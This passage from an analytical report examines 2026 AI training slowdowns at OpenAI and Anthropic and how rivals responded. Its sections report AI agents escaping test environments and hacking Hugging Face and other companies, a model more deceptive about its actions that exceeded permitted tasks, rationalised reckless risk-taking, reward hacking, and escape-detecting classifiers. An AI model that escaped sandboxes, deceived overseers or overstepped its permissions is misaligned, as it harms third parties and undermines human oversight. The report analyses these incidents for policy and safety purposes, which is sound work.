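How far they are right depends on the kind of limit. A six-month gap stays the same if everyone stops, and takes a year to cover if everyone moves at half speed. Under a common ceiling, a follower can keep advancing until it reaches the ceiling, while the leader waits there. Pachocki's proposal and Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy both work this way. A ceiling would therefore help Cohere or Bellamy's institute close the gap, if they could afford it. But they would have fewer new models to learn from, and evaluators and government tests take a larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's.

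In September, four users of AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company in an American federal court, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow development. The plaintiffs say the alleged deal will delay improvements to their paid subscriptions. American antitrust law can prohibit competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, but it generally allows them to make the same decision independently. Public endorsements of an essay are weak evidence of an agreement, and the four companies later made quite different commitments.

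The suit still gives companies a reason to present any restraint as their own decision. A public promise to slow down if a rival does could look like an offer to make a deal. Without the exemption Amodei wants, company lawyers have most reason to object to the promises that would most encourage a leader to slow down first.

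## What rivals built and released while OpenAI and Anthropic slowed in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their work without waiting for an agreement. The slowdowns were short and partial, and rivals often learned of them late, which limits what we can conclude from what the rivals did in the meantime.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic slowed

In July, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored limited code execution fairly quickly and reviewed the rest of the work case by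 case.

OpenAI also paused *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In this stage, which follows pretraining, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it was still holding some smaller experimental runs. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI had also slowed the testing and release of Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls the training pause the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

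The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems and fixed the flaws they found.

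On 28 September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI kept the underlying model for further reinforcement learning.

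In August, Anthropic at first argued that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, pointing to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Yet on 31 August, in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. Its delay to pretraining came only in November.

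| What slowed | For how long | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | 18 August, after it had ended |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | 18 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | 31 August |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | Late September |
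| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released | 28 September |

No rival could have matched OpenAI's two-week pause while it lasted, because OpenAI announced it only afterwards. The larger run stayed on hold for ten days after the announcement. After the September pause, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't say so until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In mid-October, a manager at Meta or Google could have thought the pause was still in effect.

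### What carried on

OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning lasted 25 days in total, a little under a third of the time between the July attack and 1 October. Most other work continued. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the August pause did not stop product development, most deployment or most research, and OpenAI wrote that the pause "did not halt all research". Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August, with the largest run still on hold, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour.

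OpenAI also kept building and selling. Around the time of the August announcement, it joined a data-centre project in Ohio of about 8 gigawatts, according to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*. It released GPT-6 Astra to its first customers on 3 September. Later that month, while frontier training was stopped, it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, at its developer conference, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it disclosed its own pause, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of the two companies' August measures that "neither is stopping".

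The slowdown still set OpenAI back. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and the company described "great cost and delays to frontier research". But a rival that kept to its plans could have gained at most about 25 days on OpenAI from the two training pauses, even if OpenAI learned nothing useful during them.

### What the rivals released

Meta's progress attracted the most attention. In April it released Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt AI division. In September it launched Muse, a personal assistant that reached the top of Apple's App Store, and on 12 October it released two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Mark Zuckerberg told the *Financial Times* that Meta had reached the frontier. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the entrepreneur Bill Nguyen as saying that Meta had caught up "Like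 overnight", and its headline adds that the models "kill any hopes to 'pace' it".

How close Meta came is less certain. ABC Money's *Meta Muse Wonder models launch to challenge OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) notes that Meta's claim of parity with OpenAI and Anthropic rested on its own measurements, which nobody outside the company had reproduced. The independent testers Forlini cites were favourable but more modest. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, found "a material jump" over Meta's earlier models, which doesn't show that the new ones matched the best. Another firm, Vals, ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity. OpenAI had trained the public version of GPT-6 Astra to refuse much of that work, so the ranking may be weak evidence of which company's systems are better at hacking.

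Google released more models than Meta did. It introduced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September, with restricted access at first, and Gemini 4 Carbon in late October. Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November, according to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026). Neon replaced Argon, as The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports. Including the small Hydrogen model, Google released four models in about seven weeks.

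Elon Musk's company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August and claimed that it matched GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best public model. The company didn't obviously benefit from the slowdowns. By late November, Mowshowitz thought SpaceX, which now runs the Grok business, "should probably give up and serve the compute", meaning let others use its computing power.

Chinese developers kept releasing models too. DeepSeek put out a test version of its V4 Flash model on 21 August. In September Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an *open-weight* model, meaning anyone can download and run it. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 on Artificial Analysis' main index. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 53 earlier that month, so the best open-weight models were still well behind.

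OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, within two months of slowing its work for safety. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than the old one on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the new Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, which means it may help the company develop further AI faster.

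### Which releases were already under way

A rival can respond to a slowdown only after hearing of it, and a model takes months to build. OpenAI's return gives a rough minimum for this delay. It resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October and released GPT-6.2 Astra just under seven weeks later. OpenAI already had the underlying model of GPT-6.1 Astra and probably built GPT-6.2 Astra on it. If so, a company with a finished pretrained model needs about seven weeks for another round of reinforcement learning, testing and release. A company starting from pretraining needs much longer.

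The table applies that estimate to each release, counting from OpenAI's announcement on 18 August. OpenAI staff had told a security conference two weeks earlier that the company was slowing its testing, so an alert rival might have had slightly more time.

| Release | Date | Weeks after the announcement | The most a reaction could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | Before it | Nothing |
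| DeepSeek's V4 Flash test version | 21 August | Less than 1 | The release date |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 2 | The release date |
| Gemini 4 Argon | End of September | 6 | The release date and the final tests |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | 8 | The last round of reinforcement learning |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late October | About 10 | The last round of reinforcement learning |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 13 | Most of the reinforcement learning |

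Muse Wonder, the release that commentators most often treated as Meta's answer to the slowdown, was mostly finished before Meta could have known there was one. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called it the culmination of the overhaul that Zuckerberg had begun more than a year before (Griffin, 2026, *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*). Meta could have brought the launch forward, but its only known change to the Muse schedule was a delay of several months over safety and security.

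Wang also said his team had begun work on "larger and more scaled models". Some of those could be a response to the slowdowns, but none had appeared by early December.

Forlini argues that Meta could undo a joint slowdown. This assumes a "weakest link" view, much as in Polborn's model, where a slowdown is only as good as its least cooperative member. But Meta had openly refused a joint slowdown in September, and a model that was already well advanced by then adds little evidence that Meta was unwilling to cooperate.

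### Release intervals and spending

If rivals sped up, the time between their releases should have shortened. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later and Fable 5.2 at most eleven weeks after that, so its pace hardly changed. Meta took a year to get from Llama 4 to Muse Spark, then six months to get to Muse Wonder. Meta did speed up, but this followed the 2025 overhaul.

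Google is the rival most likely to have sped up in response. It shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro and released no new top model from the early months of the year until the end of September, then released four models in seven weeks. But Google designed Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen as the large, middle and small members of one family, and companies often release a family in stages. The long gap before Argon also makes the releases that followed look faster. Argon's replacement after only seven weeks is harder to explain as planned. Google may have hurried Argon out, Neon may have turned out better than expected, or GPT-6 Astra may simply have raised the standard.

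The companies reacted to each other more visibly over products and prices. OpenAI unveiled Dots, a range of agents that competes with Muse, on 29 September, while its frontier training was still paused. Forlini reports that the success of Muse compelled it to do so. Google sold Carbon at a promotional price of $2 per million input tokens, a fifth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below its predecessor. Companies can make such changes within weeks, using models they already have. These changes show that the firms watch each other closely, but not that any of them trained models faster.

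Companies change their spending plans more slowly. Meta planned to spend $145 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, 101% more than in 2025, according to Forlini. A company can't double such spending in the last four months of a year, because it has to order chips and secure land and electricity long in advance, so Meta had evidently decided to expand before OpenAI slowed. If Meta raised its plans in response, the increase would appear in its 2027 spending and in the models it trains on the added infrastructure. OpenAI's Ohio project, which would add 8 gigawatts, suggests that OpenAI didn't expect to stay slow.

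### How the gaps changed

Artificial Analysis' index gives the clearest before-and-after comparison. In early September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were level at the top. The firm later changed its tests, so those scores can't be compared with later ones, but the newer version of the index scores both old and new models. The scores below come mainly from Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), and Neon's comes from Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*.

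| Model | Developer | Score, mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 61 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | About 57 |

Just before GPT-6.2 came out, OpenAI's best public model was about eight points behind Anthropic's and three behind Google's. The new Astra moved OpenAI back above Google and cut Anthropic's lead to three points, but OpenAI had been level with Anthropic in early September.

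The training pauses seem too short to explain all of that loss. OpenAI gained about five points in the 75 days between the two Astras, during which its reinforcement learning stopped for 11 days. At that rate, 25 more days of training would have added about two points, for a score of 64, still one point below Fable 5.2. This assumes points accumulate steadily, which they don't, and the real delay may have been longer than the pauses. The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI more in the market than the pauses did, because Carbon and Fable 5.2 competed only with the September model until the middle of November.

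Anthropic also slowed some of its training in August, and it gained on OpenAI. This makes OpenAI's loss a poor measure of how much a developer generally loses by slowing for safety. It doesn't show that developers lose little by slowing, because the two slowdowns may have differed greatly in size.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. As of September, its best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since 2024. At that rate, a complete stop of 25 days would set a developer back about one point, and a rival that worked 50% faster for ten weeks would gain about 1.3 extra points. But the best score rises in jumps as companies release models, and it went from 150 to 167 between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, so a one-point effect would not be visible.

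For the same reason, the slowdowns couldn't have changed the gap between American and Chinese developers very much. Epoch had estimated it at about seven months on average. If the whole American frontier had made no progress for 25 days while Chinese developers kept their usual pace, the gap would have shrunk to about six months, and the American frontier did keep advancing.

### The missing comparison

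Researchers can't easily tell what Google, Meta and the others would have done without the slowdowns. Every major developer learned of OpenAI's August pause at the same time, so there is no similar, unaffected group to compare them with. Comparing each company with its own past doesn't help much either, because a developer releases only a few major models a year, and a difference of a few weeks between two release intervals could be chance.

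Other events in the same few months could also have affected rivals. The Hugging Face attack could have made a rival more careful even if OpenAI had never paused. GPT-6 Astra gave rivals a stronger model to compete with and learn from. In September the industry argued publicly about pacing, and six companies signed the White House Accord. If Google had hurried in October, the slowdown would be only one of several possible reasons.

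The pauses were also too brief to test most models of how rivals respond. In the simulations and worked examples, followers have months to notice a slowdown, decide what to do and move resources. In 2026 they had ten days in one case and about a week in September before the paused training resumed. Even a rival determined to take advantage could hardly have hired people or bought chips in that time. Most rivals were quiet in 2026, but that can't show that they would also be quiet during a six-month slowdown, which remains untested.

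Internal work also makes rivals' responses hard to judge. OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra and never released it, and a rival could likewise have doubled its research effort in August without releasing anything by December. Companies' accounts of their own conduct don't resolve this. OpenAI had reason to present its pause as a responsible choice, since it was considering a stock-market listing and had failed to notice its own agents' attack when it happened. Some of the pause would have been necessary anyway to repair its security. A rival that sped up to take advantage would have had even more reason to keep quiet, because it would have looked reckless. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, told The Verge that it is "always hard to tell from the outside if a lab is sincere about pausing".

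Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing information. If they regularly recorded each company's training schedule, staffing and computing budget, they could compare what rivals planned before the next slowdown was announced with what they did afterwards. The evaluators would have to start before the slowdown, because a company asked later could misstate its earlier plans to suit itself. METR was working inside Anthropic from August, but the comparison would require the same access at Google and Meta, the rivals whose responses are in question.

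## Whether rivals took the 2026 slowdowns as a warning

A rival that takes a slowdown as a warning should check whether its own systems have the same problem. OpenAI gave its rivals two occasions to do so in 2026, when it disclosed on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face and announced on 18 August that it had paused some training.

### How news of the incidents spread

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself, and reported it before anyone had publicly identified the attacker. The following week, OpenAI (2026) explained that its own models had carried out the attack while looking for the answers to a hacking test.

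Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for models that had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. It did so in response to OpenAI's disclosure, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It stopped all its hacking tests that same day because the search had turned up worrying records. By the next day, in 141,006 test runs, it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

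Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open, and neither company had noticed. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, published its findings three days later and urged other developers to do similar reviews.

Irregular's tests for other developers had the same fault. Its spokesperson said that it notified all the "relevant labs" in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Meta learned of its incident from Irregular, and that Irregular credits Anthropic with finding the fault first. Meta confirmed the incident in early August after a press report, and promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta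 becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*).

Google said nothing publicly about its case until *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google had chosen not to publicize the episode because its model had done no damage. Google compared it to a bug bounty, in which researchers find security weaknesses and report them to the owners. It had told the three affected companies and the federal authorities.

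| Developer | How it learned of the incident | When the public learned | What made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Its own security team, though Hugging Face had already detected the attack | 21 July | OpenAI's announcement |
| Anthropic (three incidents) | Its own review, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July | Anthropic's announcement |
| OpenAI (Irregular's tests) | Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July | Early August | OpenAI's announcement |
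| Meta | Irregular | Early August | A press report |
| Google | Irregular | 18 September | A press report |
| Anthropic (fourth incident) | A further search, while collecting records for METR | September | Anthropic's announcement |

Only Anthropic says that a rival's disclosure led it to search. Its account is believable because it credits a competitor and the dates fit. But OpenAI's disclosure also reached Meta and Google indirectly, since Irregular didn't know about the fault until Anthropic found it. All the affected developers knew about the fault within about ten days of OpenAI's announcement, but the public waited nearly two months to learn that Google was affected.

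Neither Meta nor Google is known to have followed Anthropic's advice and searched its other records. In its statement to Sabin, Google described contacting the affected companies and working with Irregular on better testing, but it may have looked further without saying so. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August Irregular refused to say whether the fault had affected any other clients. Google had by then known about its own case for at least a week, so a rival's silence is poor evidence that it found nothing.

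Searching once may not be enough. Anthropic's first review missed a set of records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, including training runs, and found no other cases as serious.

### Whether the danger was the same

Anthropic was looking for the problem OpenAI had reported, a model escaping from a sealed environment, but instead found that its own models had used a connection somebody had left open. In July it called its incidents "quite different" from OpenAI's and closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, makes a similar argument about all four developers, treating the cases that involved Irregular as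 one supplier's mistake rather than four separate losses of control. If that is right, a developer that had never used Irregular had little to learn from these cases.

In September Anthropic revised its July assessment, which it admitted had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed. It had restarted its models from points partway through the incidents and added clues that their targets were real. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, carried on much as before until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing and had taken reckless risks to finish a task.

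That kind of fault could appear at any company that trains models in a similar way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on one possible cause. Its researchers trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn high scores by cheating. They then tested it in simulations, some based on details OpenAI had published about the Hugging Face attack. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other simulated systems. Anthropic's released models behaved better in the same simulations.

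Later tests were less reassuring. In a simulation based on one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models took these actions only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for real systems.

Anthropic's response is close to the best one in the models of discovered danger, where a follower runs the leader's test on its own system. Anthropic could run the test because OpenAI had published details of the attack. Because of OpenAI's report, Anthropic also strengthened the test environments as a precaution against a fault it hadn't found.

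### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic was publicly much cooler to the idea of a pause. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, it claimed that its safeguards made it unnecessary to pause its most capable models. Axios reported Anthropic's view that those safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause like OpenAI's necessary.

On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. OpenAI's pause probably didn't change Anthropic's mind, although the order of their statements suggests that it did. Anthropic said that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for "several weeks" and that most of the training had since resumed. If several weeks means at least three, Anthropic's pause began by about 10 August, before it said that it didn't need one and before OpenAI announced its own.

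If so, Anthropic's public position changed more than its conduct did. The two statements can also be reconciled, since pausing some risky environments is a smaller step than pausing work on its most capable models. Anthropic might have known before 18 August that OpenAI was slowing down, because OpenAI had said in July that its new controls were slowing its research. But Anthropic never gave a start date, so outsiders can't check the order of events.

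The reasons it gave were about its own systems. It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the setup of the test environment, and needed monitoring that could step in while a model was acting. During the pause it built a program, called a classifier, to detect models trying to get out of their training environments. It modified the classifier so that training wouldn't teach models to evade it. Some high-risk environments were still paused at the end of August, awaiting manual review or an updated classifier. The post twice cites OpenAI's July disclosure as a reason for action but never mentions OpenAI's pause.

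Anthropic had also begun slowing parts of its work well before July. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing signs of *reward hacking* (earning a high score without doing the task properly). In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Given this record, Anthropic could well have paused some training in August whatever OpenAI did.

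Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company, where managers put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, and pacing across the industry, which it says needs coordination that outsiders can verify. It placed its own measures in the first group, so by its own account it was not matching OpenAI.

### Other explanations of OpenAI's pause

OpenAI said it paused mainly because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Altman also said that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Others suggested different motives, and a rival that believed them would have had less reason to worry about its own models.

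Some sceptics online suspected that OpenAI was using safety to excuse poor business results, but their case consists almost entirely of motive. OpenAI's revenue growth had reportedly fallen behind Anthropic's in the second quarter while its losses grew, and both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. The pause may have been convenient, since investors may forgive a temporary delay for safety more easily than bad management. But the second quarter ended before the July attack, so the pause couldn't explain those results, and training brings in no revenue until a company releases the model. Disclosing that its unreleased models misbehave was also unlikely to reassure future shareholders.

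There is much better evidence for a security failure peculiar to OpenAI. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI has also conceded that its monitoring didn't cover every training and test run in which models used tools, and it spent much of the slowdown isolating its research computers. Axios reported that Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training. Astra played no part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

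OpenAI had a security failure, but its rivals had some of the same weaknesses. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, after the fact. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic weren't monitoring their models in real time. The security failure also wasn't OpenAI's only reason for slowing down. If Astra was close to a critical level of hacking ability, other developers' models could reach that level too, however well those developers secured their computers.

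Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to show more concern for safety without slowing so much that customers left. OpenAI had recently lost several senior people who worked on safety and ethics. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom thought more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause, though he also considered the effort legitimate. Anthropic had listed ways in which its incidents compared well with OpenAI's.

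Rivalry over reputation explains what the companies published better than it explains why they paused. OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after it was over, whereas a company pausing mainly for publicity would probably have announced it at the start. Anthropic would hardly have said in mid-August that it didn't need to pause if it had been competing to look the more cautious. But after two weeks of headlines about OpenAI's restraint, Anthropic had a good reason to describe its own.

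Some people in the industry credited the pauses to "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that summer in which AI company employees asked the American government for a way to slow AI development. Nolan quotes Roon, a popular pseudonymous commentator, calling the pauses a possible success for the petition. Both companies had endorsed it within hours. But OpenAI was already accepting slower research on 21 July, and the incidents had prompted the petition. Both companies also slowed alone, though only on a small scale, and the petition had called slowing alone too risky. The petition may still have made the pauses easier to announce or extend.

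### What passed between the companies

Developers learned of each other's incidents quickly, and at least one acted on the news. There is no good evidence that any developer paused because another had. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of the same kinds of work within weeks of each other, but each had found problems in its own tests, which is enough to explain the timing. In early September Nolan counted Anthropic as only the second leading developer to reveal a training pause, although Meta and Google had also had models break into other companies' systems. Zuckerberg presented Meta's delay to Muse as the company's own decision.

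The news of the incidents was much easier for rivals to act on than the August announcement. OpenAI's July report described roughly what to look for, and Anthropic needed only a day or so to find its three cases. It could also keep the results private until it decided what to publish. The August announcement included evidence that Astra might be dangerous, but rivals couldn't test that evidence because they didn't have Astra, and matching the pause would have meant losing weeks of training.

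Some of the remedies may also have spread. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced automatic monitoring that can stop a model during a task, and both brought in METR to investigate. OpenAI named METR as an outside reviewer on 29 July, and Anthropic said the next day that it was in talks with METR. A one-day gap is too short to show copying, especially since few organisations do this work, and developers facing similar failures could easily have chosen similar fixes.
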